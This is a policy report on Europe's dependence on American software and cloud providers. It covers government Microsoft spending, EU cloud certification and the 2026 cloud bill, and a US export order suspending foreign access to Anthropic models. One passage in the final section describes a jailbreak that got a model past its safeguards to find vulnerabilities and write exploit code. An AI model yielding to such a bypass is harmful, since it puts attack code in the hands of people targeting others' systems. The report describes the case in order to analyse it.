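The government also reported that 46% of its software products come from American makers, 41% come from EU makers, and 13% are open source. These percentages are based on the number of products, so a small utility counts as much as Windows. Although the government calls digital sovereignty its guiding principle, it doesn't record its software spending by country, and it said that working this out would take too much staff time.

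Officials can spend more on Microsoft without trusting Washington more. Microsoft announced a price increase from July 2026, and in *Microsoft Dependency* the law professor Kipker blames the growth in spending on product bundling and lock-in. Officials may well have become more worried about the United States in the same years that their spending rose.

Bavaria planned the biggest Microsoft purchase of any German state. *Intransparenz, Rechtsrisiken und Wertschöpfungsverlust bei der Microsoft-Beschaffung der Staatsregierung* (von Brunn, 2025), a parliamentary question by a Social Democrat, cites reports of a five-year deal worth nearly €1bn for about 270,000 workplaces, apparently without a Europe-wide tender. That would be about €200m a year (€740 per workplace), thirteen times what Schleswig-Holstein saves.

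The plan met strong opposition. Bavaria seems to have dropped or at least postponed it, since the Humanistische Union, a civil rights group, has celebrated "a victory for reason" there and writes about the plan in the past tense. Even if the deal is cancelled, Bavaria's offices still use the Microsoft licences they already have. Distrust should affect new purchases like this one first, but opponents also objected to the cost, the lack of a tender and the business that local companies would lose.

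The state of Lower Saxony agreed data protection terms with Microsoft in 2024 so that its administration could use Teams. Hamburg wanted to leave Microsoft in 2020. *Hamburg prøver igjen å bryte med Microsoft* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that the city is now trying again, with openDesk as a possible replacement. The International Criminal Court moved to the same package.

Switzerland is neutral, but its public offices face the same choice. The federal administration finished installing Microsoft 365 on about 54,000 workstations in December 2025 and will keep it as the standard, according to the Slovenian magazine Računalniške novice. The administration will also give about 3,000 staff an open-source alternative by the end of 2027. According to Netzwoche's *Bund testet Open-Source-Alternative zu Microsoft 365* (2026), it is uncertain whether the alternative will ever completely replace Microsoft.

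A standby system of this kind guards against a cut-off, but it costs extra. Microsoft loses almost nothing, so the distrust would not be visible in its Swiss revenue.

### How much money has moved

No government publishes the total that American firms lost through these switches, so any estimate is rough. The one below is meant to be as large as the evidence allows.

| Office | Who moves | Main stated reason | Licence money a year |
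|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein | about 30,000 staff | cost and lock-in | €15m |
| Austrian armed forces | 16,000 workstations | independence, data kept in-house | €5.6m |
| France (Visio) | 200,000 civil servants | security and dependence | €2m |
| Austrian economy ministry | about 1,200 staff | data protection | €0.6m |
| Danish digital ministry | under 200 staff (assumed) | dependence on a few firms | €0.1m |

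The first amount in the table is the state's own figure. The amount for the Austrian army, $6.5m, comes from the security news site Red Hot Cyber, which multiplied 16,000 seats by the list price of a Microsoft 365 subscription. The army surely paid less, since it was using an older version of Office. The French government expects to save €1m a year for every 100,000 Visio users. The amounts for the two small ministries are estimates based on €500 per person, as in Schleswig-Holstein.

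Together these switches come to about €23m a year. The German federal government has a software bill of €602.5m, and Germany accounts for roughly a quarter of the EU economy. If the other EU central governments spend in proportion, the total is about 4 × €602.5m = €2.4bn, and the switches are worth just under 1% of it. Their share of all public software spending must be much smaller, because the €2.4bn leaves out states, cities, schools and hospitals, while the €23m includes a German state.

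The estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. It omits Lyon, Copenhagen and many smaller places, and it counts French and Danish plans as already carried out. But the German Microsoft licence bill alone grew by €134m between 2024 and 2025, almost six times the value of all five switches. Even if fear of Washington caused every switch, the total effect would be much smaller than one year's growth in sales to a single customer.

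### Why others do not follow

Switching costs explain much of this. For a Swiss study from October 2026, Digitale Verwaltung Schweiz, a body through which Swiss governments coordinate their IT, had consultants examine a move from Microsoft 365 to openDesk at two administrations, with 6,000 and 1,500 staff. Netzwoche's *So aufwändig wird die Microsoft-365-Ablösung für Schweizer Verwaltungen* (2026) reports a one-off cost of seven to eight times the yearly Microsoft 365 budget. That is 25m to 30m francs for the larger administration and at least 9m for the smaller, or roughly 4,000 to 6,000 francs per employee. According to the study, a quick and complete replacement is unrealistic unless politicians accept the expense, more staff and a loss of functions.

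Under the inequality from the first section, *T*(*p* − *a*) + *πL* < *S*, this leaves little room for distrust to change the decision. If the switching cost *S* is 7.5 times the yearly price *p* and the office looks five years ahead, the saved fees would cover only 5*p*, even if the alternative cost nothing to run. For switching to be worthwhile, the expected loss from surveillance or a cut-off would have to exceed the remaining 2.5*p*, which is about 9m francs for the larger administration. At a 5% risk, the possible damage would have to exceed 180m francs.

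Schleswig-Holstein's one-off cost for 2026 is only 60% of its yearly saving. This figure is hard to compare with the Swiss one, which covers a whole migration rather than a single year late in the project. Schleswig-Holstein also moved from an older Office package that it ran itself, which is easier to replace than a cloud subscription that staff use for everything.

Specialised applications are the hardest obstacle to replacing American software. A German office may use dozens of them, for example to issue building permits or calculate benefits. Many produce letters by opening Microsoft Word in the background and filling in a template. Without Word, the clerk cannot finish the case, and only the application's maker can remove this dependence. The maker may have to do the work for a single customer, and will charge for it. This is why a fifth of Schleswig-Holstein's workplaces outside the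 tax offices still depend on Microsoft's programs.

Document formats cause similar but milder trouble. LibreOffice can open Word and Excel files, but complicated layouts may shift, and macros, small programs written inside spreadsheets, often need rewriting. An office that switches alone still receives Microsoft files from everyone else, so switching would be easier if other offices had already done it. German politicians cite a figure from ZenDiS, the state company behind openDesk, that 96% of the country's administrative staff use Microsoft products every day.

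Staff also lose tools they were used to. When Schleswig-Holstein uninstalled Office 2016, it also removed the note-taking program OneNote, and the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Drucksache 20/3831* records questions from parliament about how people were supposed to manage with OneNote's replacement. Zurich commissioned a test of openDesk as a second option alongside Microsoft 365 and found that it covers much ordinary office work but lacks important functions, according to heise online's *Digital Sovereignty*.

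Microsoft sells email, document, storage, calling and security tools in one subscription, which makes replacing just one of them unattractive. An office that switches only its calling program may still pay Microsoft the same fee. This may be why the French government expects its own calling program, Visio, to save only about €10 per user a year.

Purchasing rules also favour Microsoft. About a third of the German government's software contracts are framework agreements, in which a central office runs one tender and sets a maximum amount, and individual agencies can then order without running their own. When the tender is for Microsoft products, the bidders are typically resellers of the same licences, so alternatives such as LibreOffice and openDesk are not considered. An official who wants one of those alternatives has to define requirements, justify the choice and take the blame if it fails.

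German law has given open source priority since 2024, but *Open source software in public administration*, by the German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB), finds that the use of open source is still inconsistent. Some of the government's current software contracts run until 2031.

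## European rules for buying cloud services, from Gaia-X to the 2026 bill

Schleswig-Holstein could change the software in its own offices, but most public buyers in Europe follow purchasing habits and rules that favour the supplier they already have. Since 2019 national governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive, have tried several times to change this for all public buyers. Each attempt has raised the same disagreement over whether to exclude American companies from some contracts or to set conditions they can try to meet.

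### Gaia-X

Peter Altmaier, then Germany's economy minister, presented Gaia-X in October 2019, and France soon joined. Eleven German and eleven French companies and institutes founded an association in Brussels to write common rules for cloud services. Gaia-X never had a data centre or sold a service, although newspapers described it as Europe's answer to Amazon and Microsoft. Providers that follow the rules describe their services in a standard form, including where they keep data and which country's law applies, so that customers can compare, combine and switch providers more easily.

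Writing rules cost much less than building a cloud provider. A hyperscaler spends more on data centres in a year than any European government was willing to put into a cloud company, and the two state-backed French clouds, Cloudwatt and Numergy, had already failed. Gaia-X's founders also competed with one another, so none had much reason to pay for a joint rival.

The Gaia-X association admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei, though only companies with European headquarters could sit on its board. Common rules are of little use if the firms with most of the customers ignore them, so there was a good argument for admitting these companies, but they had no interest in making it easy for customers to leave. The French provider Scaleway, a founding member, quit in November 2021, complaining that the project was reinforcing the existing market.

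Gaia-X later published labels at three levels, the highest of which requires a provider to have its headquarters in Europe. No law required public buyers to ask for a label, so providers had little reason to pay for one. Gaia-X's rules have been more useful for exchanging data between companies, as in Catena-X, a network that carmakers and their suppliers use to share information about parts.

### SecNumCloud

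ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, introduced the SecNumCloud certificate in 2016 as a test of technical security. In 2021 the French government told ministries to choose a certified cloud service if they moved sensitive data to a commercial cloud, and a 2024 law made part of that instruction legally binding.

A new version of the certification rules added limits on ownership in March 2022. A certified provider must have its head office in the EU and keep its customers' data there. Shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of the capital or votes individually, and no more than 39% together. Google therefore cannot get its own cloud certified, however secure it is, but S3NS can get the certificate because Thales controls the company.

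The ownership limits protect much less against a cut-off than against foreign demands for data. Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, has acknowledged that certified services running American software still depend on the supplier's updates. He also points out that every European provider depends on foreign chips and software somewhere. But the amount of dependence varies a great deal, and a provider that uses open-source software can at least repair that software itself.

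### The clause that split the member states

In 2019 the EU gave its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the job of writing certificates valid in every member state. ENISA's first draft for cloud services, known as the EUCS, appeared in December 2020 and only asked providers to disclose where they kept data and which laws applied to it. *Technical is political* (Bômont 2025), a brief for the EU's security policy institute, describes how this became a dispute about the United States. After a public consultation, the Commission asked ENISA to add a requirement that data at the highest security level be out of reach of foreign law, which meant the provider needed European headquarters and majority European ownership.

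Italy, Spain and Germany joined France in supporting the clause, which resembled France's own certificate. In July 2022 Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden signed a joint paper against it. They argued that the clause shut out too many companies and added a political test to a technical certificate. AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Brussels, also opposed it, while many European cloud providers urged ENISA to keep it.

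Bômont explains the split partly by business ties. The Netherlands and Poland had agreements with hyperscalers, and French companies had spent heavily on meeting the SecNumCloud rules. The Baltic and eastern European states also worried more about Russian hackers, who attack them regularly, than about the risk that an American company might one day have to hand over files. They wanted the best protection they could buy immediately, which was often American.

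The certificate was voluntary, but NIS2, a 2022 EU law on the security of essential services, lets member states require certified providers in critical sectors, so the clause could have closed a large part of public purchasing to American firms. When ENISA kept a version of it in the May 2023 draft, twelve member states led by the Netherlands objected. The March 2024 draft dropped the clause and left the matter to national regulators. Large European companies complained that each country would now set its own conditions, which a common certificate was supposed to prevent.

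The EU had still not adopted the scheme by June 2026, when the Commission announced that work on it would resume. By then, some opponents of strict rules had begun to shift. Dutch members of parliament want at least 30% of government IT to run on Dutch or European clouds, and Denmark's digital ministry decided to replace Microsoft Office. Bômont thinks Donald Trump's re-election could bring the two sides together. She also notes that supporters of strict rules have become less confident in them, because American firms have developed sovereign clouds that formally comply and take business the rules were meant to reserve for Europeans.

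### How the Commission scored its own suppliers

The Commission could change how it bought its own cloud services without the member states' consent. In October 2025 it published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework and used it in a tender worth up to €180m over six years.

The framework divides sovereignty into eight objectives and rates a service on each from level 0 to level 4. At level 0, companies outside the EU have exclusive control. At level 2, EU law is enforceable but the service still depends on foreign suppliers in important ways. At level 3, foreign control is marginal. At level 4, Europeans control the technology completely and only EU law applies. The buyer sets a minimum level for each objective and rejects any bid that misses one. The remaining bids are scored on the share of available points they earn under each objective, weighted by objective.

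The table shows how this works for an invented bid from a European company that runs American software in its own data centres.

| Objective | What it covers | Weight | Share of points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | ownership, funding, who takes decisions | 15 | 80% | 12 |
| Legal | exposure to foreign law | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Data and AI | who can read and process the data | 10 | 90% | 9 |
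| Operational | whether Europeans can run it without the vendor | 15 | 60% | 9 |
| Supply chain | origin of hardware and software | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Technology | open standards, access to the code | 15 | 40% | 6 |
| Security | certificates, control of security operations | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Environment | energy use, recycling | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Total | | 100 | | 66 |

If the same company switched to European open-source software and raised its supply chain and technology results from 40% to 70%, it would gain 10.5 points, for a total of 76.5. That is a small gain for removing the dependence that matters most in a cut-off. The sovereignty score is only one part of the evaluation, so a lower price can outweigh it. The minimum levels are therefore stricter than the score, and a buyer who sets them low will get American technology. An energy-efficient data centre also raises a bid's sovereignty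 score, which is odd.

The Commission chose four winning bids in April 2026. Post Telecom of Luxembourg bid with the French companies OVHcloud and Clever Cloud. STACKIT, which belongs to the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, and Scaleway each bid alone. The Belgian telecoms company Proximus bid with the French AI company Mistral, S3NS and Clarence, a Luxembourg company that runs a disconnected version of Google's cloud. The Commission therefore accepted Google's software when Europeans operated it.

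*Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission was satisfied with the quality and prices on offer and wants other public bodies to follow its example. Even if the Commission spends the full €180m, it will spend only €30m a year, about 6% of what the German government's Microsoft contract cost in 2025.

### What the 2026 bill asks of public buyers

On 3 June 2026 the Commission published a "tech sovereignty" package containing a bill to support European chipmaking, an open-source strategy and the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* observes that Washington's order on Anthropic's models, issued nine days later, brought the package far more attention than it would otherwise have had.

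The open-source strategy puts the EU's yearly spending on American proprietary IT at €264bn, according to *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), published on the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech. This repeats the usual misreading of the Asterès study.

The cloud bill matters most for American sales. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) gives every member state a year from its entry into force to list the public activities that matter for "public order". These can be in energy, health, transport and other critical sectors, or in defence, policing and the courts. The government then decides whether each activity needs a cloud service of assurance level 2, 3 or 4. It does this again every two years, and the Commission can overrule a level it finds inappropriate. All other public bodies must use at least level 1.

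If an assessment shows that an office needs a different service, the office has at most 12 months to move. The bill has three exceptions, for offices that can find no adequate recognised service, that received no suitable bid for a similar contract in the past year, or that would face "disproportionate cost". Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* points out that the bill does not define "disproportionate cost". In another recent proposal, the Industrial Accelerator Act, the Commission used a presumption of 25%.

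The missing definition could decide how much the law changes. In the Swiss study of October 2026, replacing Microsoft 365 cost seven to eight times the yearly budget for the software. Most ministries could call that disproportionate, and 12 months looks very short for such a move. A ministry that wants to keep its American supplier will probably find an exception that applies.

The bill would also give European bidders an advantage in tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems. Buyers would have to award points for "Union added value", such as using software or hardware designed in the EU. The European Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 and does not want these points to decide the contract, so a bidder that earns none could make up for it with a better or cheaper offer. The preference for open source is weaker, since governments only have to "encourage" it.

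Companies do not have to follow these rules for now. Private operators in critical sectors such as energy and banking may carry out the same assessments, and the Commission could later require them to. The Commission expects regulated companies to copy public buyers anyway. If they do, the rules could affect private purchases more than public ones, because companies buy far more cloud services than governments do.

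### What the bill leaves open to American firms

The detailed criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). They get stricter with each level, and a provider that fails a lower level cannot reach a higher one.

| Level | Who can provide the service | Who checks | What is left for American firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies with an establishment, equipment and customer data in the EU | The provider itself | Probably everything they sell now from European data centres |
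| 2 | The same, plus EU staff and proof that a foreign government cannot read data or stop the service | An outside auditor | Depends on what auditors accept as proof |
| 3 | Companies under EU control, or from a country the Commission has approved | An outside auditor | Licensing software to European operators |
| 4 | Companies under EU control, using software that no foreign company controls | An outside auditor | Hardware |

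A hyperscaler would have little difficulty meeting Level 1. The level's only condition about foreign control is that the provider's home country must not require companies to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone has exploited them. China has such a rule, but the United States does not.

The most important uncertainty is at level 2, where a foreign-owned provider must show it has "legal, technical and organisational measures" that prevent its home government from reading customers' data or disrupting the service. It must also show that its owner cannot make it obey foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise. Microsoft could not honestly promise this for its Sovereign Public Cloud, because it must follow American sanctions lists. Amazon could try to rely on the German managers of its European cloud.

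The European Commission seems to doubt such claims, since it writes in the preamble that the tailored versions on sale do not solve the problem of extraterritorial law. Yet under its rules these versions can still reach level 2, and the people who judge the evidence may be more lenient. The provider chooses and pays its auditor, subject to rules on independence. The authority in the country where the provider has its main establishment then decides whether to recognise the service. For Microsoft that would probably be Ireland, which opposed the ownership clause in 2022. Other countries' authorities have 60 days to object, and the Commission settles any remaining dispute.

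Level 3 is open to foreign-owned providers only if the Commission has approved their home country. The country needs an "adequate" level of data protection and must not be able to make providers disrupt their services or enforce sanctions that the EU does not recognise. It must also give European cloud companies equal access to its own public contracts. The United States would fail several of these conditions today because of the CLOUD Act and its sanctions law. Its adequacy decision, the Data Privacy Framework, covers only companies that sign up to it, and the Commission says it would examine that limit. The Commission discussed its plans with Britain, Japan and Switzerland, which all have adequacy decisions and seem the most likely candidates.

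American software can still qualify for level 3 if a European company operates it. The operator has to block remote features that could disrupt the service, submit security-relevant parts of the code to audits and keep a plan for moving to another supplier. S3NS, Bleu and Delos could probably meet these conditions, if auditors find that their American partners do not control them. Google and Microsoft would still collect licence fees.

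Only level 4 excludes American companies' software, because no foreign company may control the software's design, development or maintenance. The bill does not cover hardware, so even a level 4 cloud could run entirely on American chips. The European Commission expects that most public services will not need level 3 or 4.

The bill may also help hyperscalers by speeding up permits for data centres, since it sets no limit on who may build them. The faster permits are meant to help triple the EU's capacity in five to seven years. Ströbele Romero reports that critics, including the European Pirate Party, expect this to strengthen the large American companies.

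### Disputes about the cost

The best-known estimate of what such rules would cost is for the dropped EUCS clause. In 2023 the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, estimated that the clause would cost the EU economy between about €30bn and €600bn a year, depending on how many sectors had to give up foreign providers. The top figure is almost twice what Asterès estimates European companies pay American firms for software and cloud services. It could be right only if many companies lost their cloud services without finding comparable replacements. The 2026 bill is much narrower. It applies to public buyers, mostly at levels that American firms may be able to meet, so ECIPE's figures are a poor guide to its cost.

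A more damaging criticism came from the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the economic case for new laws. It rejected the bill's impact assessment twice, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026). After reviewing a draft from December 2025, the Board called the ratios of benefits to costs "not plausible". After reviewing a second draft from February, it found that the benefits still appeared too high and that the estimate of transition costs was incomplete. The assessment described some of its assumptions as arbitrary, such as how much more sovereign services cost, and the Board thought that these assumptions drove the results.

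After a second negative opinion, which is normally final, a bill needs political backing to go further. The Board accepted a third version in May 2026, but it still wanted the migration costs in the main table and a better justification of how many public activities would need each level, a number required to estimate lost American sales.

The European Commission replies that public bodies will save on the total cost of running their IT and buy it faster, which should offset the expense. The prices in its April tender give this claim some support, but that tender was for new services, and the expensive part of leaving a supplier is moving existing ones.

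Inside Global Tech, Covington's blog, warns that providers will not know which level they need until governments finish their risk assessments, and that offices may postpone moving to any cloud in the meantime. Covington's clients include large technology companies, but the concern is reasonable. Governments may also assign different levels to the same activity, which would bring back the national differences that the EUCS was supposed to end.

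### Trade agreements and threats of retaliation

The EU and the United States have both signed the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which bars members from discriminating against each other's companies in the contracts it covers. Excluding American-owned providers from level 3 looks like discrimination. The European Commission relies on an exception for measures necessary to protect public order or safety, which is why the bill ties the higher levels to "public order". The Commission argues that spying, sabotage and coercion through a dominant supplier threaten public order.

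The legal case for levels 3 and 4 is strongest if governments reserve them for things like police databases and military logistics. It would be much weaker if they assigned level 3 to school email, because a court would ask why no milder requirement would work. The Commission therefore has a legal reason to keep the strict levels narrow, which would also limit how much business American firms lose.

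Supporters also complain that the American market is less open than Washington implies. The US Defense Department generally requires cloud providers to keep its data in the United States, and Washington seems to have excluded much of its purchases of rented computing from the procurement agreement. The bill's requirement of equal access at level 3 is partly a response to these restrictions.

American governments have opposed the European rules since well before Donald Trump's second term. The US Trade Representative's yearly reports on foreign trade barriers have listed SecNumCloud and the EUCS clause. Trump increased the pressure in February 2025, when he told officials to prepare tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American companies. In August he threatened countries that had such rules with tariffs and limits on exports of American chips, four days after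 the EU and the United States had promised in a joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers".

In December 2025 the Trade Representative named nine European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States. They included Mistral, which later won a share of the Commission's tender, and SAP and Capgemini, the companies behind Delos and Bleu. According to Reuters, the State Department told American diplomats in February 2026 to lobby against foreign data sovereignty laws, on the grounds that the laws raise costs and weaken cybersecurity.

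Most of these threats were about online platforms and digital taxes, so it is hard to say how much they shaped the cloud bill. The opening at level 2 may be a concession to Washington, but it could just as well be one to the Netherlands, Poland and the other states that defeated the ownership clause in 2024. The threats also helped the bill's supporters, because a threat to withhold chips in a dispute over regulation uses the leverage that worries them, although the bill would do nothing about chips.

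The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) finds that several EU organisations support the bill, while those calling it discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU. European industry groups also disagree with each other. Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, wants level 3 closed to every provider under foreign control, including those from approved countries. Bitkom, Germany's main digital industry association, welcomes the bill in its *Cloud AI Development Act* but wants it open to "trusted partners". Bitkom would find it difficult to take a harder line because its members include the German subsidiaries of American technology companies as well as their German rivals and customers.

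### Would European clouds be less secure?

Opponents of the ownership clause argued that it would force the most sensitive offices to give up the best-defended services. Hyperscalers employ thousands of security engineers and see attacks on millions of customers, which a small provider cannot match. The European Commission's Scrutiny Board also wanted a fuller analysis of unintended effects on cybersecurity, and asked that the calculation include the investment needed to maintain security.

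The Commission's bill would require a security certificate, graded "substantial" for levels 2 and 3 and "high" for level 4. This sets a minimum standard, but it does not make a small provider as good as a large one at noticing an attack in progress. The EU certificate, the EUCS, has stalled and does not exist yet, so national schemes would have to fill the gap. France has a demanding scheme, SecNumCloud, but many smaller states have none.

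The French side argues that confidentiality is part of security, so a service that resists every hacker but has to give a file to a foreign government has failed to protect it. The higher levels would protect against Chinese law as well as American. Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on the buyer. A hospital at risk of ransom attacks has good reason to prefer the larger provider, but a trade ministry preparing for talks with Washington does not.

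### Where the bill stands

The bill needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote. In early November 2026 both were still working on their positions, according to Ströbele Romero. Members of the Parliament said that month that the law should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Cattan (2026), in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, welcomes a report in the Parliament that resists the Commission's emphasis on building AI data centres quickly.

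The bill will probably have a harder time in the Council, whose members include the governments that fought over the EUCS. Once both institutions have a position, they negotiate a common text with the Commission, often for a year or more. If the law entered into force at the start of 2028, the first risk assessments would be due at the start of 2029 and the resulting moves could last until early 2030. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so most offices that leave their American providers would do so under a different president.

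## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models

Nine days after the European Commission published its cloud bill, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, which many of them had just started to use. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models down for everyone. The order covered every customer outside the United States, in allied countries as well as hostile ones, whereas the sanctions that led to Karim Khan losing his email named only him.

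### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems, under a programme named Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

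At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence to supply either of Anthropic's two newest models to any country or to any "'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times (2026). The requirement covered a bank in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for Americans too. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its older models kept working.

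Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Under its terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign staff. The organisations whose access Anthropic then restored were all American. Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers used, stayed off until 1 July, the day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce".

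### What the government feared, and what Anthropic said about it

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computing power to it. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

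David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes him as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Politico that officials had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us", according to Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The letter stressed another danger. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

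Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It ran the same tests on older and weaker models, and all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Anthropic ran its own tests and had a lot of money at stake. But nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made much the same argument in an open letter, saying that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. The government has a better case if it was worried about the next jailbreak. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. On that view, stopping Fable 5 for a while was a reasonable precaution. But this doesn't clearly explain why the precaution depended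 on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, or why OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 stayed on sale abroad.

Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the administration. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Afek Shamir (2026), an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, considers it plausible that officials wanted to stop Fable 5 for everybody and used export law because it was available. If that is what happened, allied customers lost access because of a dispute between Americans, and goodwill between Washington and their governments would not have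 protected them.

The settlement makes another sudden cutoff somewhat less likely. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Foreign customers may now face delays instead, because officials can raise objections before a release. OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in stages that same month because of government concerns.

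### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them under a 2018 law. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a Californian chip company lets an Indian engineer study a controlled design, the law treats that as an export to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

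BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic relied on two powers. The first, which the Commerce Department had never used before, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second applies where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give some basis for invoking the second power, but knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

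It is also doubtful that anything was exported. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, fit export law best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But when somebody in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server, which sends back only the answer.

A model's answer could itself be controlled technology. This might apply to working code for an attack, but not to a translated contract. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota and finds the order's legal basis at least plausible, argues that this could justify a complete ban only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they were.

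The order seems to rest on the broadest interpretation, that letting a foreigner use the running model is an export whatever the answer contains. This contradicts BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau told companies that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. Cloud providers have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June.

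The House of Representatives has acted as if BIS lacks this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The bill was still pending when the order arrived. Whether BIS already has the power is unsettled, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

These doubts did not help customers, because Anthropic complied the same evening and chose to negotiate. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls have since been lifted, so the court probably has little left to decide, and the question may remain open until another order raises it. If the Remote Access Security Act became law, a provider would have even less reason to resist. Under the CLOUD Act, Microsoft can at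 least ask a judge to cancel a demand before it hands over a file.

### How the Diffusion Rule ranked allies

The Biden administration had planned a more orderly system of AI export controls. In January 2025, in its last days in office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and much of western Europe, could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other adversaries could buy almost none. All other countries, including NATO allies such as Poland and Portugal, faced limits on how many chips they could import. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not cover people who only used a model over the internet.

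The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU's member states. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on relations with Europe, the administration's goal at the time was to make American technology indispensable.

The Diffusion Rule ranked Poland below Germany, but the ranking was public and companies had months to prepare. The June 2026 order applied the same restriction to a Canadian hospital as to a Russian spy agency, and it took effect in an evening. A company choosing a supplier for several years can plan around a low rank more easily than around a letter that could cut off its access without warning.

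A ranking then began to return, less formally. At the G7 summit in Evian in mid-June, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. CEPA warns that this would let Washington grant or take away access and leave allies competing for a place on the list. The Commerce Department has published no general criteria for joining, and it kept the power to withdraw access after it lifted the controls, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

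### What allied governments said, and what they did next

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty", and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the subject, called it a wake-up call. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Emmanuel Macron said "we won't buy any models made by these companies" if somebody could "just flip the switch" overnight. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency in 2027, said a country that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Gabriel Attal, another candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

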